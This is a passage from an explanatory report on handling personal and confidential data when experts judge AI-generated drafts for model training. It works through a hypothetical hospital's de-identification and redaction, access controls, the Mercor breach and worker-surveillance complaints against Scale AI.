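These rules may change. The European Commission proposed its own reading of the judgment in the Digital Omnibus reform package, but the Council, which represents EU governments, rejected that reading in February, according to *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026). A compromise text of 3 September would leave the general definition of personal data unchanged but state that pseudonymised data isn't personal for an organisation that can't identify the individual. It would also reinstate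 a provision on AI and legitimate interest, according to *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026). Governments are still negotiating, so the hospital can't rely on either change yet.

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital use identifiable patient records for its own operations, including some quality improvement, without asking each patient. Research usually requires the patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board. Training a model to draft replies could arguably count as either operations or research, so the hospital needs legal advice on which applies before it starts.

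HIPAA also offers a way out of the question. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains in *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) that the Privacy Rule doesn't restrict the use of health data once an organisation has de-identified it. That covers training a model and giving the data to someone else who trains one. A hospital can get there by either of two routes:

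- **Safe Harbor** requires the hospital to remove 18 types of identifier belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household. They include names, phone numbers, record numbers, all parts of a date except the year, and most places smaller than a state. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.
- **Expert Determination** requires a person with suitable statistical knowledge to find that the anticipated recipient has only a very small chance of identifying anyone, and to document the analysis.

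Safe Harbor is simpler, but it would remove the month in which Maria's kidney function fell. Expert Determination can preserve more if the specialist finds the risk acceptable. HHS acknowledges that both routes leave a small chance of identification. An American hospital, unlike a European one, can keep a code that leads back to the patient and still treat the data as de-identified, provided it doesn't derive the code from the patient's details or disclose how to reverse it. If an outside company does the de-identification, its agreement with the hospital has to authorise that work.

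Company files can contain trade secrets. Under both the EU's trade secrets directive and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if it is secret, has value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Neither law has an equivalent of Safe Harbor, and a company's pricing model can still be a trade secret after every name is removed. The owner can license the model for training, but an employee with a copy generally can't. The owner also has to impose confidentiality terms on anyone who sees the file, or it may struggle to show later that it took reasonable steps.

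Legal privilege is even harder to reconcile with training. It protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice, and in the United States it belongs to the client, so a law firm can't give permission on its own. Showing a privileged memo to an outsider can waive the privilege, which may allow an opponent to demand the memo. A lawyer from another firm who grades AI-written summaries could well count as an outsider. Even clients who are happy to help train a model may not want to take that risk, so public court filings and invented cases are more attractive for legal work.

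### When contractors have to clean their own files

In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI and Handshake, a broker that supplies experts, had asked contractors to upload real work from past or current jobs. The companies wanted actual files, such as spreadsheets, presentations and code, preferably from complex work that had taken hours or days. eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* describes each submission as a request from a manager or colleague, paired with the work the contractor produced in response. Contractors could also submit realistic fabricated examples.

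OpenAI told the contractors to remove personal information, confidential data and unreleased product details before uploading anything. It pointed them to a ChatGPT-based tool called "Superstar Scrubbing", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told Wired that an AI lab taking this approach was putting itself at risk. As Outlook Business summarises the objection, OpenAI relied on each contractor to judge what was confidential, and scrubbing may miss information embedded in code or evident only from context. OpenAI declined to comment, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs*.

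The objection seems right, and permission is a bigger part of the problem than careless redaction. A consultant who removes the client's name from a slide deck still doesn't own the deck, and may not know which of its numbers the client considers secret. As far as the reports show, the company that could give permission and identify those numbers wasn't part of the arrangement. The scrubbing tool may even have made matters worse, because a contractor who gives an uncleaned file to a ChatGPT-based tool has disclosed it to OpenAI before the tool removes anything.

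A hospital is in a better position because it holds the records, can ask its own lawyers and can run a redaction tool on its own machines.

### How automatic redaction works

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that finds personal details in text so that other software can mask them. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million at a time. It can run on a laptop, so a hospital could use it without sending any text outside its own computers. The model card, a technical document released with the model, explains how it works (OpenAI, 2026).

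Suppose Maria's message reads: "This is Maria Kowalska of 14 Mill Lane. I take warfarin, and my knee has been sore since I played the organ at St Anne's on Sunday. Can I take ibuprofen?" The software first divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary language model predicts the next token, but Privacy Filter gives each existing token a label, using the words on both sides of it. It has eight categories of private detail:

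- people's names, including usernames
- addresses
- email addresses
- phone numbers
- web and IP addresses
- dates that identify someone, such as a date of birth
- account numbers
- secrets, such as passwords

For each category, a token can begin a detail, continue it, end it or be the whole detail. That makes 32 labels, or 33 with the background label for everything else. If each word is one token, the correct labels for "Maria Kowalska" are "begin name" and "end name". For "14 Mill Lane" they are "begin address", "inside address" and "end address". "Warfarin" gets the background label.

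The model gives every token a score for each of the 33 labels. Choosing the highest-scoring label for each token separately can produce an invalid sequence, such as a name that begins but never ends. A second step, span decoding, compares whole sequences of labels and picks the permitted one with the highest total score. In an invented example, "Maria" scores 2.0 for "begin name" and 1.8 for "whole name", while "Kowalska" scores 1.5 for "background" and 1.4 for "end name". The highest-scoring labels are "begin name" and "background", but that sequence isn't permitted. The decoder picks "begin name, end name", which totals 3.4, over "whole name, background", which totals 3.3, and so masks both words.

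Users can shift this balance with six settings that add to or subtract from particular steps between labels. If the hospital subtracted 0.2 from the step between "begin" and "end", the first total would fall to 3.2 and "Kowalska" would stay visible. Settings that favour starting and continuing a detail make the filter mask more text. This raises recall, the share of real identifiers that the filter finds, and usually lowers precision, the share of masked text that was identifying. Recall matters more for confidential messages, but if the filter masks a drug's name because it mistakes it for a person's, the clinician can't judge the reply.

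### What the test scores mean

Developers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, F1 = 2PR / (P + R). F1 is a poor guide to how much sensitive information leaks because it weights the two equally. A tool with 99% precision and 93% recall has an F1 of 95.9%, and so does a tool with 93% precision and 99% recall. In material containing 10,000 identifiers, the first would leave 700 exposed and the second 100.

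OpenAI reports these results, counted by token:

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k, synthetic text in six languages | 94.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| Same test, with labelling errors corrected | 96.8% | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| CredData, passwords and keys in code (corrected) | 75.0% | 96.5% | 84.4% |
| SPY, synthetic medical and legal questions | 41.4% | 79.5% | 54.5% |
| SPY, after further training on 10% of its training data | 96.3% | 96.0% | 96.2% |

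The correction in the second row mainly raised the filter's measured precision and hardly changed its recall. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 review text that the filter had masked but the test's creators hadn't labelled, and people who checked 100 of its decisions agreed with all of them. OpenAI tried the same review on details that the filter had missed, but agreement with people was only 85%, so it left those labels unchanged.

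The SPY result is the most relevant to a hospital, and it is much worse. Part of the reason is that SPY labels only details about the person asking the question, so masking anyone else's name counted as an error. Further training fixes this by teaching the filter to leave other people's names visible, but the hospital wants those names masked. If Maria mentions her husband, Safe Harbor requires his name to be removed too. The jump from 54% to 96%, which OpenAI highlights in its launch post, is therefore not a reason to train the hospital's filter on SPY, but it does suggest that a few hundred of the hospital's own messages, labelled by its own rules, could help a lot.

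OpenAI's harder tests show where its model misses identifiers. Overall recall was 86.3% when a clue such as "my phone number is" came just before the detail, 70.5% when the clue came afterwards and 58.4% when there was no clue. (Another table in the model card gives 95.6% for what appears to be the same English set with the clue first, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.) Recall for addresses was only 41.4% even when the clue came first. Recall was 67.4% when people spelled out digits as words, which patients do, especially when they dictate messages to a phone.

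The filter's recall also varies by language, from 80.1% in Hausa to 93.1% in Portuguese on OpenAI's synthetic tests beyond the main benchmark. OpenAI warns that the filter is more likely to miss names that were rare in its training data. Minority patients' names may therefore leak disproportionately often, and an average recall figure would hide this.

All of these are OpenAI's own tests, and the medical one uses invented text. The hospital needs a test on its own messages, which it could run in a few days. Two members of its records staff mark every identifier in 200 messages by hand, settle their differences, and compare their marks with the filter's. At five per message, that gives 1,000 identifiers. If the filter finds 970, its true recall on similar messages is probably between about 96% and 98%. The staff should also calculate recall separately for names, addresses and dates, because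 high overall recall can hide low recall for addresses.

### What 97% recall leaves behind

Suppose each of the 2,000 messages contains five identifiers, and the filter has an independent 97% chance of finding each one. It would miss about 300 of the 10,000 identifiers. The chance that it finds all five in a given message is 0.97^5, or about 85.9%. The other 14.1% of messages, about 280, would still contain at least one identifier.

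At the 79.5% recall that Privacy Filter managed on SPY before further training, it would miss 2,050 identifiers and leave something exposed in about 1,365 messages. (This treats recall by token as if it were recall by identifier, which is only roughly right.)

The hospital therefore needs another check after the filter. The table shows how much that check has to find, starting from 97% recall:

| Share of missed identifiers that the second check finds | Identifiers left | Messages affected |
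|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | About 280 |
| 50% | 150 | About 146 |
| 90% | 30 | About 30 |
| 97% | 9 | About 9 |
| 99.7% | 1 | About 1 |

The second check would have to find 99.98% of what the filter missed to give a 95% chance that nothing remains, and no realistic check is that accurate. The hospital has to decide how many misses it can accept, and then limit who can access the messages so that the remaining misses do less harm.

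The table's figures also hold only if the second check doesn't share the filter's weaknesses. Running a similar model would probably help less than its test scores suggest, because both would tend to miss the same unusual surnames. For example, if a second model also has 97% recall but can't recognise 100 of the 300 identifiers the filter missed, and finds 97% of the other 200, then 106 identifiers remain instead of 9.

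Different kinds of check work better together. Simple pattern rules are bad at finding names, but they can mask every ten-digit number without relying on nearby words to identify it. The hospital can also search each message for the name, address and phone number in that patient's own record, which would catch "Kowalska" however rare the name is. A person then reads the messages after these automated checks. At two minutes each, all 2,000 take 67 hours. Records staff can do this, so the time needn't come out of the clinicians' 600 hours.

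A few missed identifiers can have serious legal consequences even when the average miss rate is low. The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. If nine of 2,000 messages still identify someone and the recipient handles them all together, the whole dataset counts as containing personal data. HIPAA's Safe Harbor method doesn't set an acceptable error rate either, and it applies to free text as much as to labelled database fields.

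### Why removing names isn't enough

Even a perfect filter would leave Maria's message recognisable to anyone in her congregation. With her name and address masked, it still describes someone who takes warfarin and plays the organ at St Anne's. "St Anne's" might not count as a private address, and playing the organ fits none of the eight categories.

Facts that many people share can identify one person when combined. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 1 in 50 takes a blood thinner, 1 in 20 has had a recent fall in kidney function, and 1 in 1,000 plays a church organ. About 2,000 people take a blood thinner. If the three facts are unrelated, about 100 of those people have also had a recent fall in kidney function, and the expected number who also play a church organ is 0.1. A message that contains all three facts almost certainly identifies one person. The EDPB illustrates this with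 a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both.

Removing a patient's name isn't always enough to meet Safe Harbor. HHS gives the example of a record that describes a patient as a former president of the state university. Another is a record of an unusually large multiple birth that the hospital knows was in the news. In a third example, a researcher employed by the hospital recognises a relative from a complicated series of operations. The hospital's 12 clinicians could easily recognise a neighbour in the same way, so it should let them decline a message and pass it to a colleague.

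A reviewer judging whether a message is safe has to imagine what other people already know. The EDPB proposes three tests of a dataset: whether somebody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or infer something new about an individual from it. If none of these is possible, the data is safely anonymous. Otherwise, it needs further analysis. The EDPB is also wary of the argument that nobody would bother trying to identify people, since motives change and identification can happen by accident.

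Free-text medical messages will often fail the first test. The reviewer can make facts less specific, for example by changing "played the organ at St Anne's" to "played a musical instrument". A clinician would still know that the knee pain followed an activity, but the congregation would find it much harder to identify the patient. These changes require judgement about which details matter medically and which ones acquaintances would recognise, and a filter that looks for eight types of detail doesn't provide that judgement.

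### Masking, substitutes or invented cases

The hospital can put a label where each identifier was, replace it with a false but realistic detail, or avoid real messages altogether. Here is how Maria's message might look under each approach:

| Approach | What the clinician reads |
|---|---|
| Original | "This is Maria Kowalska of 14 Mill Lane. I take warfarin, and my knee has been sore since I played the organ at St Anne's on Sunday. Can I take ibuprofen?" |
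| Masking | "This is [NAME] of [ADDRESS]. I take warfarin, and my knee has been sore since I [ACTIVITY] on [DATE]. Can I take ibuprofen?" |
| Realistic substitutes | "This is Helen Novak of 9 Church Road. I take warfarin, and my knee has been sore since I played the piano on Thursday. Can I take ibuprofen?" |
| Invented case | "I'm 71 and on a blood thinner for my heart. My knee hurts after gardening. Is ibuprofen OK?" |

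Masking is the easiest method to check, because everyone can see what the hospital removed, but it can remove too much. In OpenAI's advertised example of Privacy Filter, the filter masks the date of a product launch in a business email, although the date doesn't seem to identify anyone. A clinician may need to know whether a kidney test took place last week or last year, and she can't tell from "[DATE]". Numbered labels such as "[PERSON 1]" at least let her distinguish the patient from the husband. A model trained on thousands of masked messages may also start addressing patients as "[NAME]".

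Realistic substitutes avoid that problem and can preserve more of the medical information. If the hospital moves all of Maria's dates back by the same 19 days, the interval between her kidney test and her message stays the same. Substitutes also hide the filter's mistakes. A missed "Kowalska" stands out among masking labels, but when the 300 missed identifiers are mixed with 9,700 false ones, a stranger can't easily tell which are real, though someone who knows Maria would still recognise her name.

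A substituted detail can change the right answer. For example, replacing an age of 84 with 48 could make an unsafe dose look reasonable. The software must leave clinically important details alone or change them only within limits that a clinician has approved. In the United States, shifting dates may also fail to meet Safe Harbor, because HHS doesn't allow parts or derivatives of the listed identifiers, and a shifted date is arguably a derivative of the real one. A hospital that shifts dates would do better to use Expert Determination.

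Invented cases offer the best privacy, provided the author doesn't copy a real patient. OpenAI has apparently used this approach on a large scale. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026), a newsletter summary, describes Stagecraft, a project in which OpenAI and Handshake pay 3,000 to 4,000 specialists to create realistic work simulations. Each specialist develops a persona, sets goals and deliverables, and writes prompts. Handshake reviews each submission twice, then OpenAI reviews it once.

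For the hospital, wholly invented material would take clinicians too long to write and would probably be too neat. If a clinician needs 20 minutes to invent a message and a matching record, 2,000 of them take 667 hours, more than the entire budget. A language model could write them faster, but its details would be typical of such messages, and it might copy from any real records staff gave it to imitate. Either way, the author has to think of a problem before including it. Real patients mention herbal remedies that no clinician thought to ask about, or mention bleeding only in the last line of a message about a repeat prescription. A policy trained only on invented messages may never have to find such details.

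It makes more sense to mix invented and real cases. The hospital can use invented cases for the pilot, clinician training and known-answer items, where it needs to know the right answer or expects many people to see the text. For the main collection, its clinicians judge drafts against real messages and records inside the hospital. They may see more of the record than goes into the training process, since they have a professional reason to read it.

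The clinician's copy and the training copy must not differ in anything that affects the verdict. Suppose the clinician rejects a draft recommending ibuprofen because Maria's kidney function has fallen, but the training copy omits the kidney test. The reward model then receives the verdict without the fact that explains it, and may learn to penalise ibuprofen for everyone or learn nothing useful. The training copy should therefore say "kidney function fell recently", even though it can't give the date. A clinician can check this by judging a sample of the same drafts from the training copy alone. If her verdicts change, the cleaning has removed too much.

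### Redacting what the experts write

The hospital has to repeat much of this work after the clinicians have finished. The clinician's comment about Maria, "kidney function dropped in March", contains no name, but Safe Harbor doesn't allow the month of a test result. Privacy Filter might mask "March" but would leave the kidney function, which fits none of its categories.

A clinician's comment can be personal data about her as well as about Maria, because the CJEU has held that personal opinions are closely linked to the person who holds them. HIPAA doesn't require the hospital to remove clinicians' names from de-identified records, but HHS notes that other laws or confidentiality concerns may support removing them. The hospital can replace her name with C07, as it does in the provenance record, and remove identifying phrases such as "in my 20 years at the children's clinic".

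The best way to remove private information from a comment is often to turn it into a general rule. For example, "Her kidney function dropped in March" becomes "If the record shows a recent fall in kidney function, the reply should avoid ibuprofen." The rule no longer refers to the patient, and it's more useful because it applies to others. If staff only deleted the private clause, the comment would say "another reason to avoid ibuprofen" without giving the reason. The clinician who wrote the comment should approve the new wording, since a small change can alter the medical advice.

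Clinicians can reduce this work by writing in general terms. The guidance could ask them to leave out names, places and exact dates, and to state each reason as a condition. The hospital should still read all 560 comments and 48 rubrics in its plan, which would take about 20 hours at two minutes each. If clinicians also correct drafts, the corrected versions need the same check, because a clinician may add a detail from the record to make a reply more helpful.

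Rubrics need the most careful reading because the hospital will reuse them most. A clinician who writes a rubric with Maria in mind might include "Asks whether she can rest her hands before the next service". An LLM judge receives the rubric every time it scores a draft, so that line would appear in thousands of prompts. The hospital would probably also reuse it in next year's project, when nobody remembers where it came from.

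## Controlling access while experts work

Cleaning leaves some identifiers in the hospital's messages, and the clinicians need the full records anyway to judge the drafts. So the hospital also has to decide where the clinicians will read this material, who else can access it and what anyone can take away.

### Four places to work

The owner of confidential material can keep the material on its own servers and have experts work at its computers. It can let them connect from elsewhere through a locked-down remote desktop, where the program runs on the owner's server and the expert's computer receives only a picture of the screen. It can upload the material to a vendor's platform, often the one that supplies the experts. Or it can rent hardware-isolated computing, in which the processor encrypts a program's memory so that the company running the machine can't read it.

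| Workplace | Who can read the material | What can leave | Cost in speed | Attack that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's servers | Assigned experts and the owner's administrators | What the owner approves | Little for experts on site, but training may be slow if the owner has few powerful machines | A dishonest insider, or malicious code in a software update |
| Remote desktop | The same people, and anyone who can see the expert's screen | Images of the screen, but no files if the owner disables copying, printing and downloads | Logins and lag | A phone camera, a stolen password, or malware on the expert's computer |
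| Vendor's platform | Experts, the vendor's staff and perhaps its suppliers | Whatever the vendor's systems and contract allow | Usually the quickest to start | A break-in at the vendor, or reuse the owner didn't agree to |
| Hardware-isolated computing | In principle, only the approved program | The program's output | Setup time and some slowdown | Bugs in the program, flaws in the chip, or tampering with the machine |

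With hardware isolation, the processor signs a statement identifying the program it is running before the data's owner sends anything. The owner checks that this is the version it approved and only then releases the key that decrypts the data. This protects the data from the company that runs the machine, but not from the expert, who has to read the text to judge it. Hardware isolation therefore suits training and automatic scoring better than expert review. It also wouldn't satisfy the hospital's rules, because an encrypted record on a rented machine has still left the hospital.

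A remote desktop is more useful to the hospital because some clinicians will only have time for this work at home. If lag adds 30 seconds to each of the 3,000 choices in the hospital's plan, the delays add up to 25 hours, or about 4% of the budget. The hospital can't stop a clinician from photographing her screen at home, but the software can show her ID code faintly across every page, so a leaked photo would reveal whose screen it came from.

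The sensible choice is to keep everything on the hospital's own servers, with hospital computers for most of the work and a remote desktop for clinicians who need it. Using a vendor would be more convenient, but the hospital would then depend on security it can't inspect.

### The Mercor breach

In late March 2026, hackers attacked Mercor, the broker of expert work, through LiteLLM, free software that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. Mercor (2026) published its account on 25 June, after outside forensic experts had completed an investigation. A malicious actor had released altered versions of LiteLLM designed to steal credentials from any system that installed them. Credentials are the passwords and keys that programs use to log in to each other, so a thief who has them can pose as one of the company's own programs and copy whatever that program is allowed to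 read.

Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that a group using the name Lapsus$ claimed on 30 March to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data. The group posted samples that included internal Slack messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. Mercor had not confirmed that the samples were authentic or that the theft was that large.

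One of the lawsuits against Mercor gives a more detailed inventory. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a plaintiffs' law firm, lists about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal systems data. The total, just over four terabytes, matches the Lapsus$ claim, but the complaint takes its figures from public reporting, so both numbers may come from the thieves.

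Even the thieves' identity is uncertain. The complaint names a group called TeamPCP, and GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* says the evidence points to TeamPCP despite claims made under the Lapsus$ name. Biometric Update reports that researchers believe the two groups had begun working together.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the breach had exposed its proprietary datasets, and said that its users' data was unaffected, according to Benzinga. Anthropic also reviewed its exposure. The laboratories were worried about more than contractors' personal data, because the thieves may have obtained details of how the laboratories train their models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), which draws on Wired.

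By 23 April, contractors had filed at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. One suit covers more than 40,000 people. The plaintiffs say the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers. Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* summarises a complaint alleging that Mercor didn't encrypt sensitive data, limit who could access it, watch for suspicious activity or change passwords regularly.

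The plaintiffs also allege that, before the data theft, Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, used recorded job interviews to train AI models, and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor told the Journal that it "strongly" disputed the "speculative claims" and that it complied with the law.

| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
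| Altered versions of LiteLLM affected Mercor | Mercor | Confirmed by Mercor |
| Meta paused its work | Wired, then a Meta spokesperson | Confirmed by Meta |
| The breach exposed client information | Mercor, as reported by teiss | Acknowledged by Mercor |
| The attackers took four terabytes | People using the Lapsus$ name; a lawsuit | Not confirmed by Mercor |
| They obtained laboratories' training methods | Press reports | Not established |
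| Mercor neglected basic security | Plaintiffs | Disputed by Mercor |
| Mercor shared contractors' screen data with clients | Plaintiffs | Disputed by Mercor |

Mercor's acknowledgement about client information is the most important of the later findings, but that could mean anything from an invoice to a complete set of labelling instructions. Kannegieter, writing soon after the breach, also said that no outsider knew how much annotated data the hackers had.

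### Why a shared vendor concentrates the risk

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all Mercor's customers, so one altered library may have exposed the secrets of all three competitors, and none of them could have prevented this by improving its own security.

Sharing a vendor doesn't necessarily make a leak more likely. Suppose five laboratories each use a different vendor, and each vendor has an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in a year. The chance that at least one laboratory loses data is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%, and the chance that all five do is about one in 300 million. If they share one vendor with the same security, the chance of any loss falls to 2%, but a breach means all five lose data. A large vendor can also afford better security than a small one.

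However, these invented numbers leave out the attacker's choice of target. A vendor holding five laboratories' data is worth more effort to attack than one holding a single laboratory's, so its risk probably won't stay at 2%. A thief who gets in can also compare how rival companies train their models. And laboratories usually buy from several vendors, so many of them bear the shared risk without the benefit of keeping all their data in one well-guarded place.

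Stolen expert data can cost far less to buy than to collect. Kannegieter reports an alleged asking price of $1 million for a non-exclusive copy of the Mercor data, when Mercor was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day. He infers that if the theft covered a substantial share of Mercor's projects, the contractors' pay for the stolen work could be many times the asking price. He also worries that companies will invest less in such data if competitors can buy it from thieves.

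Customers could reduce the damage from a breach by requiring a separate encryption key and storage area for each project, and by having the vendor delete its copy soon after delivery. They may not insist strongly on these measures, since Mercor kept growing quickly in 2026 despite its breach. Either the laboratories thought the losses were tolerable or they had no better vendor.

### The hospital's access plan

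The hospital could suffer the same kind of attack even without using a vendor. Its staff may well use LiteLLM, or something like it, to connect the annotation program to the policy. They should install software only from a local store of versions they have checked, and wait a week or two before accepting any update that isn't an urgent security fix. More importantly, they should block outgoing internet connections from the servers that hold the messages, so that an altered library couldn't send out any passwords it collected.

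The hospital should also give each person access only to what their job requires:

| Role | Can read | Can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Messages, records and drafts in her current batch | See colleagues' verdicts before giving her own; download anything |
| Records staff | Original messages and uncleaned comments | Change verdicts |
| Model trainer | The cleaned training copy and the verdicts | Open original messages or records |
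| Project manager | Progress and agreement, by clinician code | Open patient records or the list of clinicians' names |
| System administrator | Server settings | Decrypt records alone; alter the access log |
| Privacy officer | The access log, proposed exports and the list that links codes to names | Approve an export she asked for herself |

With only 12 clinicians, the manager will probably guess who C07 is, so the codes protect clinicians better from outsiders than from colleagues.

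Small batches limit what a stolen password can expose. Each clinician makes 250 of the 3,000 choices, so if she can open only her own assignments, a thief with her login gets about 250 messages instead of 2,000. If the program releases 20 at a time and withdraws them once she has finished, the thief gets 20, unless he judges drafts to unlock more. A daily limit on batches would slow him down.

The access log should record every time somebody opens, searches, changes or exports records. If the annotation program can't log this, the server that supplies the records can. At six minutes per choice, a clinician opens about ten messages an hour. If her account opens 40 in an hour, the program should lock it until somebody has phoned her. The log should be kept on a separate machine so that an intruder who controls the annotation server can't erase it.

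Before anything leaves the protected servers, the requester lists the fields they need and explains why. The privacy officer and a member of the records staff then check the file against that list. If a trainer asks for 2,400 verdicts and the file also has a column of comments, the reviewers send the file back. The reward model and the trained policy also count as exports.

Finally, the hospital needs a date for deleting each item:

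| Item | Keep until |
|---|---|
| Project copies of messages and records | The last comparison and appeal are finished |
| Uncleaned comments | The clinician approves the cleaned version |
| List linking codes to clinicians' names | The last appeal is finished |
| Verdicts, cleaned comments and rubrics | 31 May 2031, the date in the provenance record |
| Access log | Two years after the hospital deletes the project copies |

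The patient's file stays in the ordinary records system. If somebody later questions the verdict on Maria's message, the hospital can rebuild what the clinician saw, as long as it has kept a list of the entries in the extract. The hospital has to keep the log longer than the messages because a leak may be discovered long after the project ends.

Backups often survive a deletion. If the hospital encrypts the project copies with a key used only for them, it can destroy the key when the copies are due for deletion, which makes every backup of them unreadable. Deletion is harder if a patient withdraws permission earlier. Staff start from her message number, M-0318, find judgement J-01742, and trace it to the comment and any rubric line that came from it. They can delete all of these, but they can't remove what a trained model has already learned from them.

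### Watching the people who judge

The access log protects patients, but it also shows when C07 works, how quickly she reads and how often she takes breaks. Commercial platforms can collect far more about their experts.

On 27 October 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI, the American company behind the training platform Outlier. It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers, collects huge amounts of their personal data, and forces them to undergo invasive biometric checks to earn money. noyb argues that this violates the workers' right to data protection.

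In *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, Rijo (2026) describes five complaints, each representing one worker. The grievances are about trackers on workers' devices, face checks by a company called Persona, and unanswered requests for personal data. Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead and the cases could end differently in different countries. No regulator has ruled on any of them.

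noyb alleges that trackers from companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook receive workers' IP addresses, contact details and data that could serve for targeted advertising, according to The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*. The complaints count up to 19 trackers, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group that worked with noyb, found that somebody could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole work session. Four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and received no answer. These details come from a Reuters report, The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*.

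Scale AI calls the claims that it illegally surveils workers "unfounded and inaccurate". It says it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential project information and pay people accurately. It also says it discloses its practices to workers and requires their consent. Some projects use a separate tool that records screen activity, which workers opt into and switch on themselves. A spokesperson said Scale AI doesn't sell workers' data to third parties or use it to train customers' models, according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*.

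The reply doesn't settle noyb's main point about trackers, because a company can send data to LinkedIn through a tracker without selling it. But Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* points out that such a transfer doesn't prove that anyone used the data for advertising. The regulators will also have to decide whether the workers' consent is valid. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and a freelancer who gets no work if she refuses may not have much choice.

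Screen recording can also endanger the source material. According to Centrum.cz, Outlier's August 2026 terms provide for a screenshot about once a minute on certain projects and include a warning that the images may capture private messages or information about other people. If the hospital did the same, its 600 hours would produce 36,000 screenshots, many showing a patient's record. The hospital would then have a second, uncleaned copy of the data it was trying to protect. Any keystroke recorder would also capture the clinicians' comments before anyone had removed the private details.

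The fraud that platforms are trying to stop is real. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for Outlier, Prolific and similar companies. Platforms pay according to local wages, so a European account is valuable to someone in a poorer country. If a physician passes the identity check and then sells her account, the developer may get a stranger's verdict when it paid for a physician's. A single check at sign-up can't detect the sale, but repeated face checks might.

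Each extra check also collects more data that thieves could steal. In September 2026, a breach at an identity-verification company exposed 153 million scans of driving licences, according to Techdirt. People can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. Monitoring software can leak data even without a break-in. Researchers at Northeastern University tested nine workplace monitoring platforms and found that all of them shared identifying data about workers, such as names and email addresses, with third parties.

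The conflict can't be removed entirely, but platforms could drop much of the surveillance without helping fraudsters. An advertising tracker, for example, is unlikely to reveal that somebody has rented an account. A platform could check a physician's licence against the public register, match her face to her identity document once, and then delete the video and keep only the result. To catch a sold account, a colleague could phone her at unannounced times and ask her to explain two of her recent verdicts. A stranger would find that hard to fake, and the call also tests her competence. The call costs more than an automatic face check, which may be why platforms prefer the face check.

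Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* explains that the EU's Digital Omnibus proposal would add an exception to the GDPR's restrictions on biometric data when the data is needed to confirm someone's identity.

A platform that pays people to rush will probably get more careless or chatbot-written judgements, and then need more monitoring to find them. DiPLab's Thomas Le Bonniec told Reuters that Outlier offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That allows 7.2 minutes per task for someone who works all 24 hours, or 3.6 minutes for someone who works 12.

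The hospital knows its 12 clinicians and doesn't need face scans or screenshots. It records their working times and any text they paste, so it should tell them this before they start and keep the data from the managers who decide their pay and promotion.

### Using expertise that has to stay secret

Access controls don't help when even the developer mustn't learn what the expert knows. A virologist's correction can be hazardous even if only a few people can open the file, and a government specialist who wrote down classified information might be committing a crime.

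The specialists can instead release criteria for recognising dangerous material, and let others write the examples. Suppose that a developer wants a classifier, a small model that flags requests for help with a biological weapon:

1. The specialists write general descriptions of requests that the classifier should flag and of similar ones that it should allow, such as a student's question about how vaccines work.
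2. Another specialist checks whether the descriptions reveal anything sensitive, and an official approves their release.
3. The developer uses a language model to write thousands of invented requests that fit the descriptions, and trains the classifier on them.
4. The specialists test the classifier on their own secret examples, inside their own building, and send back only the totals.

The review in the second step is difficult because a precise criterion can reveal sensitive information. Anyone who reads "Flag any request that mentions this compound" learns that the compound matters. But a vague criterion produces obvious examples, and a classifier trained on them may miss a request that only a specialist would recognise as dangerous.

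The final test shows how much the classifier misses. In a hypothetical case, it flags 88 of 100 secret dangerous requests and wrongly flags 6 of 100 harmless ones. Its true detection rate on similar requests is probably between about 80% and 93%. The developer knows that 12 dangerous requests got through but can't see which ones or why. The specialists can, and they may be able to write another criterion that catches such requests, but the classifier will keep missing them if the specialists can't describe them safely.

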